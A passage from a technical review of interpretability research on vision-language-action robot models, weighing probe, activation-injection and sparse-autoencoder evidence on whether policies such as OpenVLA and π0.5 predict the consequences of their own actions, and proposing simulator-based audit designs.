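The comparison between activations and raw embeddings is better evidence, because the baseline gets the same advantage from knowing e(t). Most of the confidence intervals don't overlap, so OpenVLA's activations contain information that helps predict the next images. This could be a forecast or other information that the baseline lacked.

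The instruction could explain the probe's advantage over the baseline. Two episodes can begin with the same view of a table but different instructions, such as opening a drawer and pushing a plate. Over the next 30 steps, the arm will go to different places. A probe that gets only the image can only predict something in between, while a probe that also gets the instruction can do much better without any information about how the arm moves. Molinari and colleagues computed the baseline's embedding from image patches alone, so it apparently contained no information about the instruction.

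Whether the activations could reflect the instruction depends on which token positions Molinari and colleagues averaged over. OpenVLA's language model receives the image patches before the words of the instruction, and each position can't use information from later ones, so the instruction can affect activations at the words but not at the patches. Molinari and colleagues write that they averaged over token positions and mention image patches in brackets. The instruction might explain the whole gap if they included the words, but it can't explain any of it if they averaged over the patches alone.

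In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models by replacing the instruction with a random sentence and counting how often the robot still completed the original task. On LIBERO's Object tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 64.9 per cent of trials, because the scene usually indicates the task. On the Goal tasks, where several tasks share the same scene, its success rate fell from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent. If information about the instruction explains why OpenVLA's activations outperform the embeddings, the difference should be largest on the Goal tasks. Adding a task label to the baseline would test this more directly.

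The activations might also describe the present scene in a form that a simple probe can read more easily than the raw embeddings. Averaging over patches, for instance, may have lost more detail from the embeddings than from the activations. LIBERO is a simulator, so an auditor could give the baseline probe the exact position of every object along with the task label. A forecast that beat this baseline would be much harder to explain by knowledge of the present.

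A smaller problem is that Molinari and colleagues could pick the best activation probe for each case from 16 candidates (four layers, two kinds of probe, with or without the raw embedding as input), but the best baseline probe from only two. The activation probes therefore had more chances of a lucky result. In 12 of the 16 cases, the best activation probe had also received the embedding. Such a probe can reasonably test whether activations add any information beyond the image, but it can't show that the activations are sufficient by themselves.

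### A gripper that always moves towards the mug

Even a probe that beat every baseline might not show whether the network predicts the effects of actions. Suppose a gripper can step one centimetre to the left or right, its policy always steps towards the mug, and the policy's activations encode only which side the mug is on. The table shows what a probe could do with that information.

| Mug | Command | In the recordings? | Gripper moves | Forecast from the mug's side |
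|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Right | Right |
| Left | Left | Yes | Left | Left |
| Right | Left | Never | Left | Right |
| Left | Right | Never | Right | Left |

The probe gets an R² of 1 on the recordings because the gripper's next position can be predicted there from the fact that the mug is on the right. That fact is not enough to predict what would happen if the gripper moved left.

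Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a general version of this. Let someone choose commands independently of what the policy would do, and score a forecast that doesn't take the chosen command into account. However good the forecast is, its average error can't fall below

I(A; Y | H),

the information that the command A gives about the outcome Y once the history H is known. If all four rows of the table are equally likely, this comes to one bit. The best that such a forecast can do is give left and right even odds. A forecast that does use the command can reduce the error to zero.

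Yu also proves that recordings may not reveal the effects of actions, for two reasons. Some actions may never occur, which is the problem in the table. Even when every action occurs often, the choice of action may depend on something that wasn't recorded. Suppose the people steering the arm can see whether the mug is full but the camera can't, and they lift full mugs slowly and empty ones fast. Fast lifts never spill anything in the recordings, so a network that learned this pattern perfectly would wrongly predict that lifting a full mug fast is safe. An auditor who wants to know what a network predicts about actions therefore has to choose the actions independently, preferably at random.

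### Policies trained with and without prediction

Some recent experiments compare two versions of a policy that differ only in training. This controls for several of the problems with OpenVLA, because both versions see the same images and instructions. In *W2A* (2026), one version of a robot model learned to reproduce features from a world model while it learned to act, and the other version learned only to act. Linear probes then read the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image from each version's activations. The average errors, in pixels, were:

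| Training | Now | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 6.4 | 13.7 | 23.8 |
| Actions and world-model features | 5.9 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

The two versions encode present positions almost equally well, so that encoding is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten pixels in the error on later positions. This is better evidence of a learned forecast than any R² from OpenVLA. It is still a closed-loop forecast, and a version with a firmer plan for its own next commands might produce it without representing what other commands would do. The table also doesn't show how much the version trained only on actions forecasts. That would require comparing its 23.8-pixel error with the error of a probe given only the present positions.

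A loss on commands alone can have a similar effect. *AdaPolicy* (2026) describes a policy trained to predict its next chunk of commands as well as the current one. Linear probes read the future positions of objects more accurately from its activations than from those of a baseline trained on the current chunk alone. Probe accuracy for a third version, trained to predict future visual features explicitly, fell between the two. A rule that banned losses for predicting observations would therefore exclude the third version but allow the first, even though probes read future positions more accurately from the first.

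### Holding the state fixed and changing the command

None of these experiments varies the command while keeping the scene the same, which is the test for action-conditional prediction. An auditor with a simulator could run one on a VLA in the following way:

1. Save the exact state of the simulator partway through a task.
2. Choose several commands, including the policy's own, slight variations on it, and commands it would never send. Run each of them from the saved state and record where the gripper and the objects end up.
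3. Feed each command into the network as if the network had chosen it, with the same image and instruction, and record the activations.
4. Train a probe to predict the outcome from the activations, and test it on states and commands that it hasn't met.

How the auditor does the third step depends on how the model outputs its commands. OpenVLA outputs a command as seven tokens in sequence, each conditioned on the ones before it, so the auditor can replace earlier tokens and read the activations that follow. A flow-matching model takes a partly noisy command as input and refines it, so the auditor can insert a different command there. A model that produces its command by regression in a single pass doesn't take a command as input, so its activations don't depend on which command the auditor wants to test. The auditor can only give that command directly to the probe.

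The probe then has both the state and the command, and it can add them itself. The test therefore needs a control probe of the same kind that receives the raw state from the simulator and the command, but no activations. If the outcome is just the gripper's position in free space, x + a, the control will be perfect and the activations can't beat it. The auditor needs an outcome that takes more work to compute. For example, suppose the gripper is at x, the mug is at m to its right, and a command of a pushes the mug only if the gripper reaches it. The mug then moves by

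max(0, x + a − m).

With the gripper at 0 and the mug at 20 centimetres, a command of 18 doesn't move the mug and a command of 22 moves it 2 centimetres. A linear probe can't compute this movement from x, m and a, because it is not a weighted sum of them. If a linear probe can read the movement from the activations, the network has done some of the computation. But even a network with random weights produces many complicated combinations of its inputs, and some of these may happen to be useful, so the probe should also predict the movement better from the trained network's activations than from those of a copy with random weights.

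Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, offer a suitable way to score the answers. They start from a saved state s, change the command from u to u + δ, and compare the true change in the outcome, Δ, with the predicted change, Δ̂:

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that ignores the command scores 1. In the earlier example, with the gripper at 0 and the mug at 20, replacing a command of 10 with one of −4 changes the outcome by −14. The formula x + a predicts this change exactly. The closed-loop formula (x + m)/2 predicts no change, so it scores 1, even though it predicted the recordings perfectly. The measure compares differences, so a constant error in the predicted position doesn't affect the score.

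Gaggar and colleagues applied the measure to TD-MPC2, a robot-learning system with an explicit forward model. They retrained only the forward model, using 100,000 interactions collected in different ways. One version was trained on an expert policy's successful runs, and another on similar runs with random noise added to the commands. The two were about equally accurate at predicting the state. But the version trained with noise was better at predicting the effect of a changed command, by about 16 per cent in a cube-pushing task and about 48 per cent in a peg-insertion task.

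So even a component that receives the action and has learned to predict can model the action's effects poorly. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that a world model can keep its errors low by relying on "visual inertia", the tendency of scenes to continue as they have been going, while hardly responding to changes in the action. If this happens in models built to predict, it is even more likely in a VLA that learned only from demonstrations, so a low forecasting error in a VLA is even weaker evidence that it has learned what actions do.

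A sensible first trial of the test would use a network known to contain a forward model. *pico-WAM* (2026) describes a convenient one. It encodes a small image and the positions of an agent and a block as 128 numbers, which feed two separate networks. The first is a policy that chooses actions by imitation, and the second predicts what happens after a given action. A sound test should find action-conditional prediction in the second network, and should not find it in the policy merely because the two share an input.

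Gaggar and colleagues point out that precise resets are possible only in a simulator. An engineer can put a real arm back roughly where it was, but the mug will be slightly out of place and the joints will have warmed up. For small changes of command, these differences could be as large as the effect being tested.

### The proposed VLA-Dreamer test

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposes a test that does vary the action. It would freeze the vision encoder of a VLA, either OpenVLA or π0-FAST, and train a new network to predict the next image embedding from recent embeddings, the arm's joint positions and a command. The training data would mix demonstrations with random actions, which would avoid the gaps in the mug table. Further probes would try to recover object outlines and depth from the predicted embeddings, to measure how quickly the predictions drift from reality.

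Even a positive result would not show that the VLA itself predicts, because the new network would learn the effects of commands from its own training data. Success may not even require robot training. As the paper notes, the earlier DINO-WM work predicted future embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision encoder that has never controlled a robot. OpenVLA's vision encoder is partly built from DINOv2. The experimenters could credit the VLA only if they ran the same procedure on the original DINOv2 and it did worse.

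A negative result would be equally hard to interpret, although the paper would take it as a sign that VLAs lack an implicit world model. The language model that processes the embeddings has billions of parameters, and it could predict the effects of commands from information that the new network failed to use.

The proposal's later stage may be more informative. After training the predictor, the experimenters plan to improve the VLA by reinforcement learning inside the predictor, and they expect this to give the VLA an inner model of consequences. Running the same action-varying probe on the VLA before and after the reinforcement learning could show whether it does.

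### Signals of success and failure

Another line of work asks whether a VLA's activations show how well a task is going. This comes close to what a planner needs, because a planner has to judge how its possible actions will turn out. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO's Goal tasks, with 311,719 frames in total. They gave every frame a value. In a successful attempt of length T, the frame at time t got

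v(t) = 0.99^(T − 1 − t),

so the last frame has a value of 1 and a frame 69 steps earlier has a value of about 0.5. Every frame of a failed attempt got 0. They then trained linear probes to predict these values from various networks and tested them in two ways, on new attempts at familiar tasks and on tasks left out of the probe's training.

| Source of the features | R², familiar tasks | R², new tasks |
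|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projections | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Joint positions and similar readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose vision encoders, yet they score almost as well as the two VLAs, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Even random projections, which involve no learning, reach most of that score. On new tasks, the best features in both VLAs came from the vision encoder, which runs before the language model and the part that produces commands. Much of the signal is therefore in the image. A frame that shows the plate near its destination is more likely to come late in a successful attempt, and a good representation of the image is enough to detect that. Robot training may have added a few hundredths of R² at most.

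OpenVLA's early version supports this reading. It scored 0.54 on new tasks, nearly matching the final version, although Molinari and colleagues found little sign of forecasting in it. Information about success and information about the next images evidently don't have to develop together.

A technical problem in extracting the features would explain π0's puzzling result at least as well as Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a network specialised for producing actions discards information about outcomes. π0.5 also uses flow matching to produce its commands, yet it has one of the best scores. And π0's best result on new tasks, which was far below the score for random projections, came from its vision encoder, where specialisation for actions should matter least.

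### Controls for shortcuts

A probe could predict success from uninteresting clues, such as how much time has passed or which task the robot is doing. When Zhang and colleagues tested these clues separately, elapsed time gave an R² of 0.03 and task identity gave roughly zero. They then paired frames from the same task and time step whose values differed by at least 0.2, and checked whether the probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher value. The main π0.5 probe did so for 94 per cent of 4,605 pairs. When they randomly swapped the labels within pairs, it was right half the time, as expected.

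An audit for self-prediction should use this well-designed control. It rules out elapsed time and the task as explanations, but not the current state of the scene. At step 80, the plate may be halfway to its goal in one attempt and untouched in the other, and a person looking at the two frames could usually tell which attempt was going better. Zhang and colleagues also report the paired test only for π0.5's features, so we don't know whether DINOv2 would do just as well.

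Two other results make it doubtful that the probe reads the VLA's own estimate of success. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image and changed the instruction, the original instruction got the higher score in only 53.7 per cent of pairs. An estimate of success at the requested task should have been higher for the original instruction much more often, because the frames came from attempts at that task. The probes also did poorly on new tasks outside LIBERO. On the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, the probe on π0.5's vision encoder scored 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on new ones, which is far worse than always guessing the average. An audit that tests its probes only on familiar tasks could miss this kind of failure.

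### Who predicted the plate?

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 chunks of commands. The experimenters saved the state of the simulator, ran the first five commands of every chunk, and applied the probe to the image that resulted. If any of these short runs completed the task, they chose the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise they chose by a combination of the probe score and the simulator's reward. They then restored the saved state and carried out the chosen commands. Success rates over 300 episodes (150 for the drawer) were:

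| Task | π0.5's usual choice | Random choice among the 16 | Choice with simulator and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

Seven points of the gain on the plate came from choosing at random. Random choice also meant stopping to choose again after every five commands, which may have helped the arm correct its mistakes. The remaining gain of nearly 11 points is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it isn't all due to the probe, because the selection also used the simulator's reward and its check of whether the task was complete. Zhang and colleagues report no run that used those two signals without the probe.

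The simulator's role is decisive for the question of self-prediction because the simulator computed what each chunk of commands would do to the plate, and the probe only rated the resulting image. The complete system made and used action-conditional predictions, but its forward model was the simulator, which was outside π0.5. The experiment shows that information in the VLA's features can help to evaluate a predicted outcome that comes from something else. An inspector who found such a probe attached to a robot would need to look for what produces the outcomes it rates.

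In a related study, *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla avoid the simulator but predict only failure. They trained probes to read the direction of the next movement from the part of π0.5 that produces commands. The probes' confidence was the best internal sign of whether an episode would fail. A control with probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful direction labels mattered. But low confidence about the direction of the arm's next movement may only mean that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, which can make it fail even if it does not represent the failure in advance.

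### Information with little effect on the arm

A probe shows only that information is available, and a VLA may use very little of it. Jiang and colleagues kept a scene the same but changed the instruction to ask for a different object that was visible and within reach. On LIBERO's Object tasks, π0.5 went for the newly requested object in 13.0 per cent of trials and for the usual one in 86.5 per cent. The other three models went for the new object in less than 2 per cent of trials. Two of them, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, so learning to predict video had not solved the problem. On real robots, π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, behaved in much the same way.

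Linear probes recovered the requested object from the models' activations with high accuracy. Changing the instruction also altered the commands that Jiang and colleagues could read from intermediate layers, but it rarely changed which object the arm picked up. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction's words contributed little to the choice of commands compared with the image, and that attention for the new object's name could stay on the old object in the image.

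The requested object is much simpler to represent than the effects of a motor command, and the models' developers wanted it to guide the arm. If even this information can be present in the activations with so little influence on the arm, an accurate forecast found by a probe could have just as little. Researchers have to change the activations and observe the robot to find out whether the forecast affects its actions.

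## What happens when a robot model's activations are replaced

Several teams have tested which of a VLA's activations affect the robot's movements by changing them while the robot is working. The most drastic method is activation injection, in which researchers record a network's activations during one task and write them into the same network during another. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used this and related methods on five VLAs and on ACT, a small imitation-learning policy that takes no instructions. They ran more than 420,000 trials, nearly all in simulation.

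### Copying one task into another

The VLA they studied most closely, π0.5, has two parts, a backbone and a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert reads the backbone's activations and produces a chunk of 50 commands by flow matching. It has 18 layers, and each layer keeps a separate list of numbers for each command. The 50 positions that hold these lists are called action tokens.

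Call the recorded task A and the new one B. At every time step t of task B, Grant and colleagues replaced the expert's activations h with the recorded ones,

h_B(t) ← h_A(t),

in the last two layers and for all 50 action tokens. The camera images and the instruction still came from B. Suppose that A was to pick up a mug, and that the mug now stands 12 centimetres to the right of where it stood during the recording. The arm could respond in four ways.

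| What the arm does | What this would imply |
|---|---|
| Carries out B | The replaced activations don't determine the task, or the rest of the network compensates for them |
| Reaches for the mug in its new place | The activations carry a goal, and the rest of the network works out the movement from the current scene |
| Repeats the old reach and closes on empty air | The activations carry the movement itself, and nothing after them checks it against the scene |
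| Moves incoherently | The injection has disrupted the network, so the result says little |

The second response would be consistent with a policy that evaluates consequences, but a policy that simply steers towards the mug in the image would also produce it. The third would show that the policy doesn't evaluate consequences after the point of injection, but it wouldn't show what happens before that point.

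### What the arms did

To decide which task an arm was following, Grant and colleagues compared its commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B. They used the cosine, which is 1 for two commands in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones:

Δ = cos(injected run, A) − cos(injected run, B).

A positive Δ counts in favour of A. The main results leave out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

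| Model | Episodes | Followed A | Completed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Counting near-ties leaves π0.5 at 99.6 per cent but lowers X-VLA to 39.5 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs its commands directly as numbers) to 77.9 per cent. ACT provides no evidence either way, because the injection didn't change its commands.

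With random activations of the same size, π0.5 followed A in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance, so the effect depends on what the recorded activations contain. Their order matters less. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded time steps, the arm still followed A in 87.0 per cent of 54 episodes, so a high score doesn't mean that the arm reproduced A's movements in sequence. Comparing whole paths is a stricter test, and on LIBERO's Goal tasks 90.7 per cent of 270 injected runs were closer to A.

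They repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task and gave the block-stacking instruction, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

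Then they moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and opened it again. If another block was there, the arm picked it up.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning activations that reproduce the path of a particular task at fixed positions in the workspace, whatever the scene contains. They use this to explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres.

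### How much of this is playback

A detail of the robot experiment makes these results much less informative about foresight. Flow matching reaches a command by adding steps to random noise. Suppose that the noise was 2 in the recorded run and the final command was 10, so the steps added up to 8. If researchers overwrite the last two layers at every step, the network outputs those same steps again. With new noise of 3, the result is 11, wherever the mug is. In general,

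new command = recorded command + (new noise − old noise).

Grant and colleagues derived this formula and confirmed in simulation that reusing the old noise reproduces the recorded command exactly. They also reused the old noise on the UR10e, because leftover noise had otherwise weakened the effect and disturbed the gripper. The real arm was therefore playing back recorded commands and went to the recorded position. A robot with a perfect forward model would have done the same if it made its forecasts before the last two layers, because those forecasts could no longer change the command.

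The results for partial injection are also close to what simple averaging would produce. Grant and colleagues mixed the two sets of activations at both layers as (1 − α)h_B + αh_A. The arm followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes with α at 0.25, and in 34 of 35 with α at 0.5. If the last layer roughly passes on what it receives, mixing twice gives A a final share of 1 − (1 − α)², which is 44 per cent when α is 0.25 and 75 per cent when it is 0.5. The arm seems to follow whichever task has the larger share.

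SmolVLA's much lower score may partly reflect a weaker injection. In most of these networks, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole stream in π0.5, but in SmolVLA they could replace only one of the amounts that each layer adds, so information about scene B could still get through. They attribute the difference to the way SmolVLA connects its two parts. SmolVLA's score of 52.1 per cent is the average of 78.6 per cent for injection into the action expert and 25.6 per cent for injection into the backbone.

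Without injection, however, the UR10e running π0.5 reached for the object in its new place when given the instruction for the recorded task. The fixed coordinates therefore came from the recording, and the policy could adapt to at least this change when it ran normally.

A less invasive intervention changed only the backbone's activations, so the action expert could still respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words, and it completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then wrote the backbone's average activations for the true instruction into the positions of the filler words. Successes rose to 137, almost as many as with the true instruction (139). Adding a single direction to the activations produced 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction. The backbone's activations can therefore specify what to do while the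 expert computes how to do it. Any policy that follows instructions would need this division, whether or not it plans. The researchers recorded the activations in the same scenes where they used them, so the test doesn't show how the expert would perform in a new layout.

### Features from single demonstrations

An auditor who doesn't know what form a self-prediction would take can't easily train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to search without choosing a quantity in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations h from a few entries in a learned dictionary:

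z = TopK(W₁h), ĥ = W₂z.

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is called a feature. Researchers look for what the moments when a feature is active have in common. They can then add the feature's direction, a column of W₂, to the activations and watch what the robot does.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. Most features, which they call memorised, were active for long stretches of one demonstration or of a few demonstrations that shared a scene. General features were active briefly at the same kind of event in many scenes, such as when the gripper closed on an object.

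| Model and data | Features | Classed as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |

These percentages come from an automatic classifier that Swann and colleagues fitted to only 30 hand-labelled features for each dataset. For LIBERO, its estimate of the probability that a feature is general is

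σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here o is how often the feature switches on per episode, c the share of episodes in which it is active, a its typical peak, and r the fraction of an episode for which it stays on. Consider a feature that comes on exactly once in every episode (o = c = 1), with a peak of 0.5, for a tenth of the time. The formula gives 0.43, so the classifier would probably count it as memorised although it appears in every scene. Swann and colleagues acknowledge errors of this kind and recommend comparing the percentages between models and datasets. The comparison suggests that more varied training data produces a larger share of general features.

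Steering with two of the general features had clear effects in simulation. The first feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When Swann and colleagues kept adding its direction, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. The second is active while the arm carries an object, and grows stronger as the arm approaches the destination. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination empty-handed in all three tasks they tried, and in one of them the arm pushed the basket out of the way. If any part of π0.5 predicted that an empty gripper would deliver nothing, that prediction wasn't enough to override the steering.

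These features represent the current phase of a movement, or how close the arm is to finishing it. Memorised features could also support a forecast, because a network that recognises a particular demonstration could have stored what came next. This would be a closed-loop forecast at most.

Mai and colleagues apply the same measures of feature activity to world-action models, including the activations that represent an imagined future. Those activations would be a good place to learn what features for predicted outcomes look like before searching for them in a VLA.

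### Features tied to events

Swann and colleagues started with features and then looked for matching events. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They found the main turning points in the gripper's path and grouped similar ones, such as approaches, grasps and releases. Then they ranked every feature by how sharply its activity changed at those moments and set the top features to zero one at a time.

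In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of these event-related features lowered the success rate by an average of 19.2 points, from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent. Removing features that were merely very active lowered it by about 4 points, and removing randomly chosen ones made no real difference. Timing evidently helps identify features that OpenVLA relies on.

Removing a single top-ranked feature from π0.5's backbone lowered success by no more than 3 points on average, whichever ranking Jin and colleagues used. In the action expert, removing any of the top features reduced success to nearly zero in most cases, whether the researchers chose them by timing or by overall activity. They interpret this as a sign that the expert is sensitive in general, since the event-related features were no more important there than other active ones.

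Smaller changes reveal more about how the policy controls the arm. Multiplying one feature in the expert by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual, and a different feature in another task added 7.2 centimetres. The arm still completed the task in all 50 of these trials, so the policy must have corrected for the extra height in its later commands rather than replaying a stored sequence. But it received new camera images as the arm moved, so it could have made those corrections without predicting the extra height.

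Jin and colleagues note that they define events by the gripper's motion alone, so a mug that slips while the gripper continues on its usual path would not count as an event. This is a serious gap for an audit of self-prediction, because a slip is the kind of moment when the predicted and actual results differ.

### Assumptions that fail on robot models

Most of these methods come from research on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that they rely on convenient properties of language models that other models may not have. It lists seven cautions, labelled A1 to A7, and sorts VLAs into seven types, each of which lacks between two and six of these properties. The methods still produce plausible numbers when these properties are missing, but the numbers no longer mean what they do for a language model. Five of the properties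 it discusses are easy to check against the experiments on robot models.

| In a language model | In many VLAs |
|---|---|
| There is one residual stream | The backbone and the action expert each have their own |
| One matrix converts activations into scores for words | The expert's activations become motor commands, which have no vocabulary |
| All layers have the same structure | Some layers read the images or the instruction and others don't |
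| Each output takes one pass through the network | Flow matching takes several passes, starting from random noise |
| There is a correct next word to check against | Many commands can be equally good, so researchers have to run the robot |

The first difference explains why the same edit can be harmless in π0.5's backbone but severely damaging in its expert. An auditor who tested only the backbone might conclude that no feature mattered. The fourth difference causes the leftover noise in Grant and colleagues' simulations.

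The second difference rules out a common way of naming features, which is to see which words they make more likely. This method still partly works in the parts of a VLA that come from a language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports internal directions in π0 and OpenVLA that correspond to words for speed and direction, and uses them to change how robots move. The expert has no comparable method, and there may be no everyday word for the predicted position of an elbow.

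Uneven layers affect a popular shortcut. Activation patching, a smaller relative of injection, replaces the activations of one layer at a time and measures how the output changes. This is slow, so researchers often estimate the change from the network's gradients:

estimated effect = (new activations − old activations) · gradient of the error.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimate with the real effect of changing an instruction. The estimate was reliable for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. The effects in GR00T N1.7 were mainly in the early layers that read from the backbone, while those in π0.5 were in the earliest layers and a few later ones. A search that worked on one robot model could therefore miss the important layers of another.

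Replacing a model's activations with an accurate reconstruction can still make the robot fail. Jin and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for OpenVLA's layer 16 captured 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, but when they replaced the activations with this reconstruction, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. They explain that a small error can make OpenVLA select the wrong bin for a number in its command, and that such errors accumulate over many time steps.

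Grant and colleagues found something similar in π0.5 when they averaged the activations over the 50 action tokens, reconstructed the average with a sparse autoencoder and wrote the result into every position. The reconstruction error was at most 5 per cent of the variance, but the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. When the autoencoder treated each token separately, the success rate was 81.3 per cent. They suggest that the differences between tokens indicate to the expert whether it is approaching an object, handling it or finishing. SmolVLA did equally well with either method. In three other models, most of the damage disappeared when they left the original activations in place and added only the autoencoder's edits, but they didn't try this on π0.5.

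Averaging activations over positions is common in this field. Swann and colleagues did it before training most of their autoencoders, and so did the experimenters who probed OpenVLA for information about the next images. If a policy made separate predictions for its tenth and fortieth commands, averaging would remove the differences in activations that distinguish them.

### Stored movement or foresight

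Apart from the injection results, there is good evidence that some fine-tuned VLAs rely on stored movements. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. In their own trials of one task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one series but succeeded on 23 and 20 out of 25 in the two neighbouring series. A policy that worked out where each reach would end should not fail so abruptly. The large share of memorised features also suggests reliance on stored movements.

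Fine-tuning may have produced much of this. LIBERO has only 40 tasks, many in the same scenes, so repeating a demonstrated path is an easy way to match the demonstrator. A policy might evaluate consequences before fine-tuning, then stop after thousands of training steps in which it never needed to. Grant and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data tenfold, and π0.5 followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes each time. This doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a cause, because they changed the number of demonstrations but kept the same tasks. And if overwriting the last two layers reproduces the recorded command, no training data could have made much difference. They predict that more varied data would weaken the effect, but testing this would require injection at an earlier layer.

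Injection could also hide a prediction that exists. It replaces the activations at every time step, so a policy that detected its mistake could not correct it. The injected activations are also unusual for the network. In one comparison, only 0.4 per cent of them fell within the range that covers 95 per cent of ordinary activations, or 9.1 per cent when that range included the recorded tasks. A mechanism that compares expected and actual results might not work on such inputs.

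Evidence that a policy isn't replaying a stored movement doesn't by itself show foresight, because the policy may be reacting to what it currently sees. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped π0.5's action expert from reading the image while it produced commands, and the success rate fell from above 93 per cent to between 0 and 4. The expert clearly needs the current scene, but it would need it even if it were only steering towards a mug or finding its place in a memorised sequence. The UR10e that reached for the moved object and the arm that recovered from lifting a bowl too high may both have been reacting to what they saw.

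To separate these explanations, researchers would have to replace a predicted outcome and leave the movement alone. Suppose that an arm has to reach past a glass to get to a mug. An experiment on a flow-matching policy in a simulator could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune two copies of the policy on the same number of demonstrations. Use a few fixed layouts for one copy and constantly changing layouts for the other, and keep some layouts for testing.
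2. In the test layouts, train a probe on an early layer to predict whether a partly finished command will knock the glass over. Vary the commands and use the same control probes as in the test for action-conditional prediction.
3. Take a harmless command that is only partly finished. At one layer and for one pass, shift the activations so that the probe predicts a falling glass. Leave the rest of the network running.
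4. Let the policy finish the command, and compare it with the one it produces from the same noise after a random shift of the same size.

A policy that replays stored movements or only reacts to the image should respond no differently to this shift than to a random one. A policy that uses predictions should move the gripper away from the glass. Shifting the activations the opposite way during a dangerous command, so that the probe predicts a standing glass, should make this policy more likely to carry out the command. If only the copy with varied training responds in these ways, narrow fine-tuning is a likely reason for the replay in earlier experiments.

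The shift might still act as a direct instruction to move right, the same circularity problem that came up with the Sokoban agent. Mirror-image layouts can test this. An instruction to move right would send the gripper right in both layouts, whereas a false prediction that the glass will fall should send it away from the glass, whichever side the glass is on.

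## Looking for the robot's own body inside its controller

If a policy moves its gripper away from a glass because it predicts that the glass will fall, that prediction is about the glass. It may say very little about the arm. A forward model can cover both, but an auditor has to test for them separately. Write b for the state of the robot's body and w for the state of its surroundings. Then

(b′, w′) = f(b, w, a; θ, φ),

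where θ stands for lasting facts about the robot, such as the weight of its forearm, and φ for lasting facts about the surroundings, such as gravity. A prediction is specific to the robot's body if it changes correctly when θ changes, while predictions about other objects stay the same.

Most robots keep one body throughout training, which makes θ hard to find. Training can build a constant forearm mass into the network's weights, so no activation has to represent it, and a probe can't learn to read a quantity that never varies. Researchers can instead change the robot's tasks and look for what stays the same in the network, or change its body and look for what differs as a result.

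### Neurons that persist from task to task

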